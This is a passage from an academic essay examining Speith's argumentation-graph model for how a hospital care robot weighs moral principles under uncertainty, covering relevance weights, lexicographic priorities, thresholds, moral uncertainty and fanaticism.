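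The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to such thresholds. One is that any particular number seems arbitrary. The other comes from an example by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop them is to shoot them. You may shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose but not one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of being unaware, and the highest acceptable risk of killing an innocent person is 15%. You may then shoot either skier alone but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

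Speith allows subjective principles into the model, partly because a robot that finds an applicable one may be able to skip the graph and save time, but the graph is built for objective principles. Speith's main objection to the intersection is that it ignores how probable each case is and how important each principle is. The robot has both pieces of information, and the graph combines them.

### From cases and principles to reasons

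The graph $\Gamma = \langle V, E \rangle$ consists of a set of arguments $V = V_1 \cup V_2 \cup V_3$, one subset for each layer, and a set of edges $E = E_{1,2} \cup E_{2,3}$, which run from each layer to the next. Every edge is a support. If a principle forbids an option, the graph records this only by leaving out an edge. The robot builds a new graph for each decision and stores it with the decision so people can examine it later.

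The first layer has one argument for every possible case and every principle that applies in it:

$$V_1 = \{\mathit{Arg}^{\omega}_{\psi} \mid \omega \in \Omega_\theta,\ \psi \in \Psi^{\omega}\},$$

where $\Psi^{\omega}$ is the set of principles that apply in case $\omega$. Each argument has three premises:

1. The case is $\omega$.
2. Principle $\psi$ holds.
3. If the case is $\omega$ and principle $\psi$ holds, the permitted options are $\mathit{Perm}_\psi(\omega)$.

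The argument's conclusion is that the permitted options are $\mathit{Perm}_\psi(\omega)$. There are two such arguments at the patient's door. In one, applying the rescue principle to the resuscitation case leads to the conclusion that only answering is permitted, and in the other, applying the battery principle to the water case leads to the conclusion that only charging is permitted.

These two arguments have incompatible premises, since a single request can't be for both things. In one of Dung's frameworks, they would probably attack each other. Speith instead treats them as the thoughts of someone working through the possibilities. The first premise is therefore a supposition, and the number on the edge reflects the robot's doubt about it.

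The construction assumes that the robot has the same options in every case, which isn't always true. Speith imagines a robot that is about to enter one of three rooms, each with a different access code, but doesn't know which one. If all three codes count as options, the robot has a two-thirds chance of trying a wrong one. Speith leaves this problem open.

An edge runs from a first-layer argument to the second-layer argument for each option that it permits:

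$$E_{1,2} = \{\langle \mathit{Arg}^{\omega}_{\psi}, \mathit{Arg}_{\phi} \rangle \mid \phi \in \mathit{Perm}_\psi(\omega)\}.$$

The strength of the edge is the probability of the case times the relevance of the principle:

$$\mathit{strength}_{\mathit{protanto}}(\langle \mathit{Arg}^{\omega}_{\psi}, \mathit{Arg}_{\phi} \rangle) = P(\omega \mid \theta) \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi).$$

Relevance is a weight that depends on the rank of the principle. One of the formulas that Speith suggests gives 2/3 to the higher of two principles and 1/3 to the lower, which produces these edges:

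| Case | Probability | Principle | Relevance | Permitted option | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation | 0.1 | Rescue | 2/3 | answer | 0.067 |
| Water | 0.9 | Battery | 1/3 | charge | 0.300 |

If a principle permits several options, each receives the full strength, not a share of it. Lower-ranked principles still count when a higher-ranked one applies, whereas the deontic filter would ignore them.

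Baum, Hermanns and Speith say little about why the two numbers should be multiplied. In the 2018 workshop paper, Baum and colleagues note that both are weights, so multiplying them seems right, and they leave other methods to future research. Tenenbaum calls the general idea the multiplicative model and argues that people who base morality on rules should reject it. The model makes sense if the aim is to bring about as much of some value as possible, as when an investor compares expected returns. But in Tenenbaum's view, a rule against killing forbids a certain kind of act rather than requiring you to keep the expected number of killings low.

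In Tenenbaum's example, a driver could save days by taking a truck across farmland where children often play, but the children are too short to see from the cab. Taking the short cut would be wrong, even if the truck were carrying food to a town with a famine. During the harvest, when the children have to stay away, the driver should take it. Tenenbaum therefore agrees that probability matters, but on this view the risk changes what the driver is doing. Driving where children are likely to be is a different act from driving through a field that is almost certainly empty, and moral rules can treat the two acts differently without multiplying probabilities by harms.

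In the hospital case, this would mean writing a rule about leaving a patient who may be dying, instead of one who is. Such a rule is close to what Speith calls a subjective principle, although Tenenbaum's rules usually wouldn't include numerical thresholds. People can judge such risks as they arise, but designers would have to describe each one in advance. Multiplication gives the robot an answer for every probability, and it is consistent with Tenenbaum's view of the truck case that, other things being equal, a higher chance of saving someone never weakens the case for trying. But it also assumes that halving the probability of an emergency halves the strength of the reason to respond, which the rescue principle does not imply.

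### Adding up the reasons for each option

The second layer has one argument for each option that at least one first-layer argument permits. Speith writes the set of these options as

$$\mathit{Perm}(V_1) = \bigcup_{\mathit{Arg}^{\omega}_{\psi} \in V_1} \mathit{Perm}_\psi(\omega),$$

so the second layer is $V_2 = \{\mathit{Arg}_{\phi} \mid \phi \in \mathit{Perm}(V_1)\}$. The first-layer arguments that permit option $\phi$ form the set $\mathit{Support}(\phi)$. The number of premises in $\mathit{Arg}_{\phi}$ depends on how many there are:

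1. For each argument in $\mathit{Support}(\phi)$, there is a reason of a certain strength that supports the permissibility of $\phi$.
2. If reasons with strengths $s_1, \dots, s_u$ support the permissibility of the same option, there is an overall reason for its permissibility with strength $s_1 + \dots + s_u$.

The conclusion states the total. Every second-layer argument then has an edge to the single argument in the third layer, so $E_{2,3} = V_2 \times V_3$, and this edge carries the total as its strength:

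$$\mathit{strength}_{\mathit{overall}}(\mathit{Arg}_{\phi}) = \sum_{\mathit{Arg}^{\omega}_{\psi} \in \mathit{Support}(\phi)} P(\omega \mid \theta) \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi).$$

At the patient's door, each option has only one reason in its favour, so the moral strengths are 0.067 for answering and 0.300 for charging.

Summing the strengths of the reasons matters once there are more cases. Suppose the 0.9 is divided between water, with probability 0.6, and a quick tidying-up, with probability 0.3. Both tasks have low priority and both would strand the robot, so the battery principle applies to each. There are now two reasons to charge, with strengths 0.2 and 0.1, and the total is still 0.3. The total should stay the same because a longer list of tasks gives the robot no new reason to charge. If only the strongest reason counted, charging would fall to 0.2. With five equally likely low-priority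 tasks, each would have probability 0.18, and charging would fall to 0.06, below answering. The moral ranking would then depend on how finely the designers had divided the tasks.

Because the sum has this property, there is a shorter way to write it. Since each of Speith's principles has a single condition and a single restricted set, the strength of an option is

$$\mathit{strength}_{\mathit{overall}}(\mathit{Arg}_{\phi}) = \sum_{\psi \text{ permits } \phi} P(c_\psi \mid \theta) \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi),$$

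where the sum runs over the principles whose restricted set contains $\phi$. Each principle contributes its relevance times the probability that it applies. Whether contributions from different principles should also be added together is more controversial, and Speith presents addition only as the most intuitive method.

Let $p$ be the probability that the request is for resuscitation. The moral strengths of the two options are equal when

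$$\tfrac{2}{3}p = \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. Both strengths are then 0.222. Below that probability the moral reasons favour charging, and above it they favour answering. So there is still a tipping point, but nobody has to choose it separately, since it follows from the weights of the two principles.

With these weights, the probability threshold for answering is too high for a hospital. The moral part of the calculation favours leaving a patient who has a 30% chance of needing resuscitation, because the rescue principle counts only twice as much as the battery principle. The rescue principle would have to count more than nine times as much as the battery principle to favour answering when the chance is 10%.

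### Making the choice

The third layer has one argument, $\mathit{Arg}_{\mathit{dec}}$, which selects an option. Speith gives it the following premises:

1. For each option in the second layer, there is an overall reason of a certain strength that supports its permissibility.
2. The function $\mathit{force}$ turns this strength into the strength of a reason to perform the option.
3. The expected utility $EU(\phi \mid \theta)$ gives the instrumental reason to perform the option, meaning how well it serves the robot's job.
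4. The robot should perform the option that jointly maximises the moral and the instrumental reasons.
5. To do so, it should pick at random from the options with the highest sum of the two.

The conclusion is that the robot should perform the option it has picked:

$$\phi_{\mathit{out}} = \mathit{pick}\Big(\operatorname*{argmax}_{\phi \in \Phi} \big(\mathit{force}(\mathit{strength}_{\mathit{overall}}(\mathit{Arg}_{\phi})) + EU(\phi \mid \theta)\big)\Big).$$

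The second premise is new in the dissertation. In the workshop paper, the second layer produces reasons for an option, and the final argument adds their strength directly to the expected utility. Speith's second layer produces only reasons to believe that an option is permissible. Good grounds to believe that you may spend your holiday in the Alps don't give you a reason to go there unless you also have a desire, such as wanting to ski. The function $\mathit{force}$ supplies the robot's equivalent of a desire to act permissibly. When relevance is a plain number, as it is here, Speith thinks it plausible to leave the strength unchanged.

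Expected utility is likely to favour charging at the patient's door, because a stranded robot can't do its job. If it is 0.2 for answering and 0.5 for charging, the totals are 0.267 and 0.800, and the robot charges. These utilities also move the tipping point. If they stay fixed while $p$ changes, the totals are equal when

$$\tfrac{2}{3}p + 0.2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p) + 0.5,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.633$. The robot now leaves unless the chance that the patient needs resuscitation is almost two in three. Speith defends adding the two quantities by comparing them to physical forces, but the result clearly depends on the scale on which the designers measure utility.

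### The procedure as an algorithm

Speith also gives pseudocode that computes the choice without first building the graph. It goes through the cases one by one and keeps a running total for each option, and the robot can reconstruct the graph afterwards if somebody wants an explanation. With some corrections, the procedure is:

```
for each option φ in Φ:
    strength[φ] ← 0

for each case ω in Ω_θ:
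    for each principle ψ that applies in ω:
        for each option φ in Perm_ψ(ω):
            strength[φ] ← strength[φ] + P(ω | θ) · relevance(ψ)

for each option φ in Φ:
    total[φ] ← force(strength[φ]) + EU(φ | θ)

return an option with the highest total, at random if there is a tie
```

For the request at the patient's door, both strengths start at 0. The resuscitation case adds 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.067 to answering, and the water case adds 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.300 to charging. The last loop adds the expected utilities, and the procedure returns charging.

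The most important correction is to the line that updates the strength. The dissertation gives the amount to be added as $P(\phi) \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\phi)$, but $\phi$ is an option and only principles have relevance. The formula for the edges shows that Speith meant the probability of the case times the relevance of the principle. Elsewhere, Speith defines a probability for options, but it is the probability that the option is available, which the model assumes to be 1. If a programmer multiplied that probability by the relevance of the principle, answering would get a strength of 0.667 and charging 0.333, whether the chance of a resuscitation was 10% or one in a million.

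The printed version also returns the first of several tied options, although the final argument requires a random choice. It leaves out $\mathit{force}$, but this makes no difference as long as $\mathit{force}$ changes nothing. More seriously, its last loop covers only options that some principle has permitted, so it returns nothing if no principle permits any option.

### Options that no principle permits

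That last loop matches the 2018 workshop paper but not the dissertation's final argument. In the workshop paper, Baum and colleagues choose from $\mathit{Perm}(V_1)$, the options that at least one applicable principle permits in at least one possible case. In the dissertation's final argument, the choice is from all of $\Phi$. An option that no principle permits has no argument in the second layer, so the 2023 formula works only if the option's moral strength counts as 0. The option can then still be chosen if its expected utility is high enough.

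Baum and colleagues say that with the narrower choice, the robot may not be verifiably ethical, but at least one applicable principle is guaranteed to permit what it does in at least one case that it considers possible. The corresponding passage of the dissertation necessarily omits this guarantee.

The guarantee matters most when the patient is certain to need resuscitation. Answering then has a moral strength of 0.667 and charging has none. In the earlier example of the dying patient, the expected utilities were 5 for answering and 12 for charging. With these values, the 2018 version still excludes charging, so the robot answers. Under the 2023 formula the totals are 5.667 and 12, so the robot charges and leaves the patient to die, which is the behaviour that led Baum and colleagues to introduce principles. Speith could reply that a robot with this much knowledge should use the ordinary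 deontic filter, which would make it answer.

But neither the filter nor the 2018 guarantee helps if the resuscitation is even slightly uncertain. Suppose its probability is 0.999. The battery principle now permits charging in a case with probability 0.001, which gives charging a moral strength of 0.0003, enough to make it a candidate in the 2018 version too. The totals are about 5.67 and 12, and the robot leaves under both versions.

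In other situations, the 2018 version is too strict. Suppose a robot in Jill's place has one principle, which permits only the drug that will cure the patient completely. The principle permits B in one case and C in the other, but never A. The 2018 robot therefore has to choose between B and C, and it kills the patient half the time. The 2023 robot can choose A. If the principle has a relevance of 1 and the utilities are the encyclopedia's values, the totals are 90 for A and 0.5 each for B and C.

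It gets this right only because its utilities happen to include the patient's survival. The moral strengths alone favor the dangerous drugs, at 0.5 each, over the safe one, at 0. If utility measured only how many requests the robot handled, all three drugs might score the same, and the robot would then give B or C.

The better remedy is to write principles that permit the safe compromise. A higher principle against giving a fatal drug would permit A and B in one case and A and C in the other. If this principle has a relevance of 2/3 and the principle about complete cures has a relevance of 1/3, drug A has a strength of 2/3, while B and C each have a strength of 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. The moral reasons now favour A, and both versions of the model can choose it, provided that expected utility doesn't outweigh those reasons.

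The same applies to the care robot. Suppose it could also call a nurse to look in on the patient. Neither of its principles permits this, so the 2018 robot could never do it. If the designers added calling a nurse to the permitted options of both principles, that option would have a moral strength of 0.067 + 0.300 = 0.367, more than either answering or charging. An option that is acceptable in every case gets support from all of them. The cautious robot also looked for such an option when it intersected the permitted sets, but the graph still works when none exists.

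The 2018 version has more trouble when no principle applies. Suppose the robot has 10 units of energy at the patient's door and a nurse has told it that the request is not urgent. The rescue principle doesn't apply, and neither does the battery principle, because even the longest tidying-up would leave enough energy for the trip back. By the rules of the deontic filter, every option is permissible overall. But without an applicable principle there are no first-layer arguments, and therefore no second-layer arguments, so the 2018 robot has no options to choose from. It would stop during an ordinary errand, even though its principles satisfy the liveness axiom. The pseudocode in the dissertation has the same fault. Under the dissertation's final argument, however, every option has a moral strength of 0, so the robot does whatever is most useful.

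A related problem arises if the robot has 10 units and there is still a small chance that the patient needs resuscitation. The rescue principle gives some support to answering, and no principle supports charging. The 2018 robot must therefore answer, even if the chance is one in a million and charging would be far more useful. Some hospitals might want such a rule, but Baum and colleagues did not intend to create one. In the water case, the robot may take either action, but the graph does not show this permission because it comes from the absence of a principle.

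A simple change would remove both faults. The robot could choose from the options that are permissible overall in at least one possible case:

$$\bigcup_{\omega \in \Omega_\theta} \mathit{Perm}(\omega).$$

Liveness ensures that this set is never empty, and when no principle applies, the set contains every option. A robot that is certain of a resuscitation still cannot leave to charge. But the change would not help Jill's robot if its only principle demanded a complete cure, and a one-in-a-thousand doubt would still make charging a candidate.

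## How much weight each principle gets

At the patient's door, the moral reasons favoured charging because the rescue principle had a relevance of 2/3 and the battery principle 1/3. The ranking only puts the rescue principle first and the battery principle second, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would fit it equally well. With those weights, the moral reasons would favour answering whenever the chance of a resuscitation was above 1/10, instead of above 1/3.

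MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same gap in moral theories that only rank options from best to worst. Any numbers in the right order represent such a ranking equally well, so the distances between them have no meaning. The argumentation graph needs meaningful distances because it multiplies relevance by probability and adds up the results.

Baum and colleagues and Speith leave the choice of numbers to the designers but state some conditions. The basic one is monotonicity. Principles of the same rank have the same relevance, and in the 2018 workshop paper a higher-ranked principle always has more:

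$$[\psi] \succ [\psi'] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathit{relevance}(\psi) > \mathit{relevance}(\psi').$$

The 2023 dissertation weakens $>$ to $\geq$. Designers could then give every principle the same weight, and the ranking would have no effect on the graph. None of Speith's examples does this, and the strict version seems better.

### Weights that let minor duties add up

Speith calls a relevance function Archimedean if enough lower-ranked principles can always match a higher-ranked one. Whenever $\psi$ outranks $\psi'$, there must be a whole number $n$ such that

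$$n \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi') \geq \mathit{relevance}(\psi).$$

Any positive numbers meet this condition, however far apart they are. The formula that Speith suggests gives a principle at rank $m$ of $t$ the weight

$$\frac{2(t-m+1)}{t(t+1)}.$$

Two ranks get 2/3 and 1/3, and three ranks get 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The weights of the ranks always add up to 1.

A drawback of this formula is that the balance between the top two ranks depends on how many ranks lie below them. Suppose the designers add eight minor rules about noise and tidiness, each with its own rank below the battery principle. None of them applies at the patient's door, yet the rescue principle counts only 10/9 times as much as the battery principle instead of twice as much. The moral reasons then favour leaving whenever the chance of a resuscitation is below 47%. Designers can avoid this by making each rank's weight a fixed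 multiple of the next one's. If the multiple is ten, the tipping point is 1/11, or about 9%, however many ranks are added below.

A more basic problem appears when several minor duties favour the same option. Suppose the robot works on a larger ward and can answer a request from room 1, give a patient medicine that is due, or take water to four thirsty patients. The request has a 10% chance of being for resuscitation. The rescue principle has rank 1 and the medicine principle rank 2. At rank 3, the designers have written a separate principle for each patient's water.

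The formula gives strengths of 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 for answering, 1/3 for the medicine and 4 × 1/6 = 2/3 for the water. The moral reasons therefore favour the water, and would still do so if the patient in room 1 certainly needed resuscitation, because the strength of answering would rise only to 1/2.

Speith introduces Archimedean weights by suggesting that the robot should prefer many low-priority deliveries of medicine to a single medium-priority one. But the graph counts each principle once, regardless of how many patients it covers. If the designers had written one principle about water for the whole ward, it would have carried the same weight however many patients were thirsty. The robot's choice would therefore depend on how the designers worded the rules.

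Steeper weights help up to a point. If a rescue counts 1,000 times as much as a glass of water, giving water can outweigh a rescue that is certain only when more than 1,000 patients are thirsty. But if the chance of a resuscitation is one in a million, a single glass of water outweighs it. Since every real list of principles is finite, designers can always choose finite weights that protect a rescue that is certain from any combination of lesser duties. They need something other than finite weights only if they also want to protect very improbable rescues.

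### Weights that never add up

Speith imagines that a hospital might want exactly that: a robot that always tries to resuscitate if there is any chance of success, whatever other good it could do. The weights must then satisfy the opposite condition,

$$n \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi') < \mathit{relevance}(\psi) \quad \text{for every } n.$$

No two finite positive weights can make one principle outweigh another in every case. Baum and colleagues mention infinite weights, but 10% of infinity and 20% of infinity are both infinity, so a robot facing two possible emergencies would weigh them equally even if one was twice as likely as the other. Baum and colleagues also concede that infinite weights would bring back genuine moral dilemmas.

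Lexicographic weights solve both problems by replacing each number with a list. A principle at rank $m$ gets a list of $t$ entries, in which entry $m$ is 1 and the rest are 0. The robot multiplies these lists by probabilities, adds them entry by entry and compares the totals from the first entry onward. A later entry matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. At the patient's door, answering has the strength (0.1, 0) and charging has (0, 0.9), so answering wins because its first entry is larger.

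It would also win with a strength of (0.000001, 0). Speith explains the condition as meaning that lower-ranked principles can't outweigh a higher-ranked one whose probability is the same or greater. But with the lists, the higher-ranked principle wins however small its probability is.

This makes the lower ranks almost useless. Any request might be urgent, so a robot guided by its moral reasons alone would never act on the principle about recharging. It would answer one request after another until its battery was flat, and then it could not resuscitate anyone.

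The robot's choice also changes abruptly when the probability of a resuscitation rises above zero. If the patient certainly wants water, the moral reasons favour charging, but if there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a resuscitation, the reasons favour answering. This violates an axiom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls continuity, which requires that a forbidden choice stay forbidden when the probabilities change very slightly. Someone who believes in absolute priorities may reject the axiom, but a robot that estimates its probabilities from hospital records can hardly tell zero from one in a billion.

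Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute priorities have this kind of problem wherever they occur. One example is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training, so if any chance of one takes priority, all charitable money should go to art and none to the poor. If a masterpiece takes priority only when it is certain to result, the view has no practical effect, because nobody can be certain of producing one.

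Huemer considers the defence that absolute weight should attach only to features that many acts certainly lack. The usual candidate is an intention to harm innocent people, since a pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians but may know that this is not its purpose. Huemer doubts that people can be completely certain even of their own intentions. The defence works better for the robot, because the model treats some variables as known. For example, whether a rule against opening the drug cabinet before a nurse has entered a code applies depends only on whether the code has been entered. The probability that it applies is always 0 or 1, so the robot's choice is never determined by a small chance that it does. Lexicographic weights suit rules like this much better than they suit the rescue principle.

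### Trade-offs between some ranks only

Speith also describes a compromise in which many low-ranked duties can outweigh a few middling ones, but nothing outweighs a resuscitation. Each rank $m$ has a neighbourhood, which consists of the next $i$ ranks below it:

$$N_m = \{\Psi_j \mid m < j \leq m+i\}.$$

The size $i$ can be anything from 0 to $t-m$ and can differ from rank to rank. Enough principles from inside the neighbourhood can outweigh a principle at rank $m$, but no number from outside it can. The weights are Archimedean if all the neighbourhoods are as large as possible, and lexicographic if they are all empty.

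The definition allows combinations that no weights can satisfy. Suppose the designers want medicine to be able to outweigh a rescue and water to be able to outweigh medicine, but don't want water to outweigh a rescue. If ten medicine principles match the rescue principle and ten water principles match a medicine principle, then a hundred water principles match the rescue principle. In general, if $n$ principles of rank 2 match one of rank 1 and $k$ of rank 3 match one of rank 2, then

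$$nk \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi_3) \;\geq\; n \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi_2) \;\geq\; \mathit{relevance}(\psi_1).$$

So if enough water can outweigh medicine, and enough medicine can outweigh a rescue, then enough water can outweigh a rescue. Conversely, if enough water can outweigh a rescue, it can also outweigh medicine, which has no more weight than a rescue. The ranks must therefore form separate blocks of consecutive ranks, with trade-offs within each block but none between blocks.

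Speith proposes such blocks for the care robot as one good design among several, but they are the only neighbourhoods that work. With five ranks, the definition allows 120 ways of assigning neighbourhoods, of which only 16 work.

In Speith's illustration, the five ranks form the blocks {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}. Each principle's list then has one place per block instead of one per rank. On the larger ward, a sensible division might be {1} and {2, 3}. If the formula for two ranks sets the weights inside the lower block, the rescue principle gets (1, 0), the medicine principle (0, 2/3) and each water principle (0, 1/3). The three methods then give these strengths:

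| Option | Archimedean | Lexicographic | Blocks {1} and {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer room 1 (10% chance of resuscitation) | 0.05 | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Give medicine | 0.33 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.67) |
| Take water to four patients | 0.67 | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 1.33) |

The Archimedean weights favour the water, and the lexicographic weights and the blocks favour room 1. If the robot learned that the request from room 1 was not for resuscitation, the lexicographic weights would favour the medicine and the blocks would favour the water.

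Blocks let the robot weigh its everyday duties against each other, but the top block still has the problem with tiny probabilities. The hospital must also draw a sharp line between blocks. With this division, no number of missed doses can outweigh the slightest chance of a resuscitation, even though a missed dose can sometimes be fatal. Moving medicine into the top block would fix that, but then enough missed doses could outweigh even a certain resuscitation.

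### Precaution and thresholds

Speith doubts that one method is right for every machine. A system that controls a nuclear power station might use lexicographic weights for decisions that involve the precautionary principle, a risk-management rule for rejecting options with uncertain and possibly harmful effects. A system that can do less damage might use Archimedean weights.

The power station is a hard case because caution can favour either action. Suppose a cracked pipe would require the system to shut the reactor down, and a failing electricity grid would require it to keep the reactor running to power the cooling pumps. The principles behind these two requirements share the top rank, and the two faults never occur together. If the chance of a crack is 10 in a million and the chance of a grid failure is 11 in a million, lexicographic weights favour running the reactor, regardless of any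 other reasons to shut it down. The choice then depends on a difference of one in a million, and nobody knows such probabilities that precisely.

Threshold principles, which apply only if their condition is probable enough, would let the system ignore both faults. The cutoff is arbitrary, and as the example of the two skiers showed, two acts can each fall below it even though together they exceed it. Huemer finds the same inconsistency when the priority is to achieve something. You have $20,000 for charity, and each of two artists needs $10,000 to keep working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold, so each gift on its own is a mistake and the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above the threshold, so giving to both is right.

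The robot would have this problem with two patients. Suppose its threshold is 5% and each patient has an independent 4% chance of needing resuscitation. If it considers the patients separately, it is permitted to ignore both requests. If it considers the chance that at least one of them needs resuscitation, which is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, it is not. Speith describes one version of the threshold principle that applies to a single variable, such as whether a particular patient is dying, which encourages considering patients separately. Designers would do better to write the condition for the whole ward.

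Speith suggests, without proof, that suitable weights can provide some of the benefits of threshold principles. They can in the case of the patient's door, where a rescue principle that counts 19 times as much as the battery principle puts the tipping point at exactly 5%. If a second principle of the lower rank also favoured charging whenever the patient wanted water, the tipping point would move to 2/21, or about 9.5%. This seems better than a fixed threshold, because the risk the robot accepts depends on what it would gain. However, the hospital can't announce a single figure in advance.

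*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance under risk. One way to attempt this is to treat sufficiently small chances as zero and apply the priority strictly above that level. Baum and colleagues consider a similar step, dropping options with very little support to keep the graph small enough to compute, but they see no theoretical reason for it. If the top rank uses lexicographic weights, though, there is a theoretical reason, because remote possibilities would otherwise decide almost everything.

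The cutoff would have to apply to the total probability that a principle's condition holds, not to each case separately. Suppose the robot ignores anything below 0.1%, and the chance of a resuscitation is 0.4%. If the designers distinguish five equally likely causes of collapse, each case has a probability of 0.08%, and the robot would ignore all five. Even when the designers apply it to the total, the cutoff is a threshold, so the problem of the two artists arises again.

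### Importance and confidence

All these methods assume that the principles are correct. But a hospital may be unsure whether a principle is correct, which is a different question from how important it is. The two questions are easy to confuse in Speith's formula, because weights of 2/3 and 1/3 add up to 1 and so look like probabilities.

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish a person's credence in a moral theory, or how confident they are in it, from the choiceworthiness the theory assigns to each option. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for choosing an option are according to that theory. When a person has some credence in several theories and the theories provide comparable numbers, they should multiply the choiceworthiness each theory assigns to an option by their credence in that theory, add up the results for each option and choose the one with the highest total.

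Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates this with someone who could lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. The person has a credence of 1/3 in Kant's ethics, on which telling the truth scores 10 and lying −100, and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which telling the truth scores 1 and lying 2. Weighted by credence, the totals are 4 for telling the truth and −32 for lying. The person should tell the truth, although the theory that recommends lying is twice as credible, because much more is at stake if Kant was right.

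Neither version of the argumentation graph has a place for such credences, but it would be easy to add one. If $C(\psi)$ is the designers' confidence in a principle, the strength of an edge could be

$$P(\omega \mid \theta) \cdot C(\psi) \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi).$$

Suppose a hospital is certain that its robot should keep the corridors clear. The hospital is only 20% confident that the robot must respect a wish that a patient expresses while confused, but if it must, respecting the wish is nine times as important as keeping the corridors clear. When both principles certainly apply, the principle about wishes has a strength of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the one about corridors has a strength of 1. Designers who mistook relevance for confidence would give the principle about wishes a strength of 0.2, and clear corridors would take priority.

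A doubtful principle can determine the choice if its weight has no limit. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity, so the theory Doug almost completely rejects determines his choice. Philosophers call this fanaticism. A top-ranked principle with lexicographic weights would likewise override the robot's other moral reasons, even if the designers were only 1% confident in it.

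MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that ordinary risk raises the same problem, for instance when someone offers a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves it there should also solve it for moral uncertainty. Baker doubts this, because one standard solution is to put an upper limit on all values, and a person who is unsure about morality cannot rule out theories without such a limit. One such theory holds that each additional happy person makes the world better by the same amount, however many there already are. Baker adds that comparing lists place by place does not help, because any real chance of a gain in a list's first place still decides the choice.

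Another reply is that the theories can be compared differently. The calculation for Doug assumed that absolutism and utilitarianism agree about the value of saving a life and differ about lying. They could instead agree about lying and differ about lives, so that absolutism treats saving a life as infinitely less important than utilitarianism does. Saving ten lives then belongs in the first place of the list for utilitarianism, where MacAskill and colleagues give lying a score of 99, against −1 for absolutism. Doug should then lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. They admit that the original comparison seems more natural, but think Doug should give the alternative some credence. The reply avoids an absurd result, but it makes the decision depend on a very small credence in an unnatural way of comparing theories.

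The robot's designers have an easier problem than Doug. He has to take the stakes as each theory describes them, while the designers set the weights themselves and can keep them finite. That prevents fanaticism, but it lets enough minor duties outweigh a rescue. The designers also need only a scale for one hospital's rules, not one that Kant and the utilitarians would both accept. If the staff disagree about the ranking itself, however, the designers again face the problem of comparing theories.

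Fanaticism would also make such machines harder to accept. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) argues that a society is unlikely to trust artificial agents that can entirely ignore moral views in which it has high confidence. The paper proposes treating moral theories like people whose interests a society has to combine. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents in simple simulated environments and found that dividing confidence among several theories helped to curb the extreme behaviour that can come from following only one. Moral uncertainty can thus moderate a machine's behaviour or let a fanatical theory control it, depending on the rule for combining the theories.

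### Weights that depend on the situation

Fixed weights may be a mistake. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the principles might depend on the context, and connect this with particularism, a view associated with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Particularists hold that no general principles govern what people ought to do, because what counts as a reason varies unsystematically from one situation to another. A patient's request for water is normally a reason to bring some, but if the patient must not drink before an operation, the same request may be a reason to take away the jug.

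Speith's view that a power station and a hospital need different weights is much milder, since each machine can still have a fixed set of weights. Weights that vary within one hospital are harder to accommodate, but designers can handle them by splitting a principle in two. Giving medicine on time could rank high in intensive care and low on a ward where patients are about to go home. Designers could also let the weight depend on the case. The 2018 paper's notation allows this because it attaches relevance to the first-layer arguments, each of which combines a principle with a case, whereas the dissertation attaches relevance to the principles alone.

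A designer can write exceptions into a principle's condition in the same way. Baum and colleagues note that some applications may need reasons that silence other reasons, as the friend's phone call silenced the promise to go to the station. The condition could be that a promise binds only until the other person releases you from it.

All these repairs require someone to describe the relevant differences in advance. A particularist would reply that the exceptions are endless, because any feature that matters in one situation may not matter in the next, or may count the opposite way. If so, no relevance function is correct, and the designers could at best learn rough weights from cases that people have already judged. But the objection is weaker for a care robot than for human morality as a whole, because the robot has two options and a limited number of possible tasks, and a hospital can examine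 all of them before switching it on.

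## Whether permissions can be added up into reasons

Whatever weights the designers choose, the robot uses them in the same inference. At the patient's door, the request is for resuscitation with probability 0.1 and for water with probability 0.9. The argument for charging has four steps:

1. If the patient wants water, the battery principle permits charging.
2. So there is a reason for the permissibility of charging, with a strength of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.300.
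3. The strengths of all such reasons for the same option add up. Charging has only one, so its total is 0.300.
4. This total is also the strength of the robot's moral reason to charge.

Nothing is wrong with the first step, which only applies the principle. The rest of the argument is open to question.

### From being allowed to having a reason

A sign that permits you to park in a street until noon doesn't give you a reason to park there. Speith accepts this, so the dissertation uses the function $\mathit{force}$ to convert reasons to believe that an option is permissible into reasons to take it.

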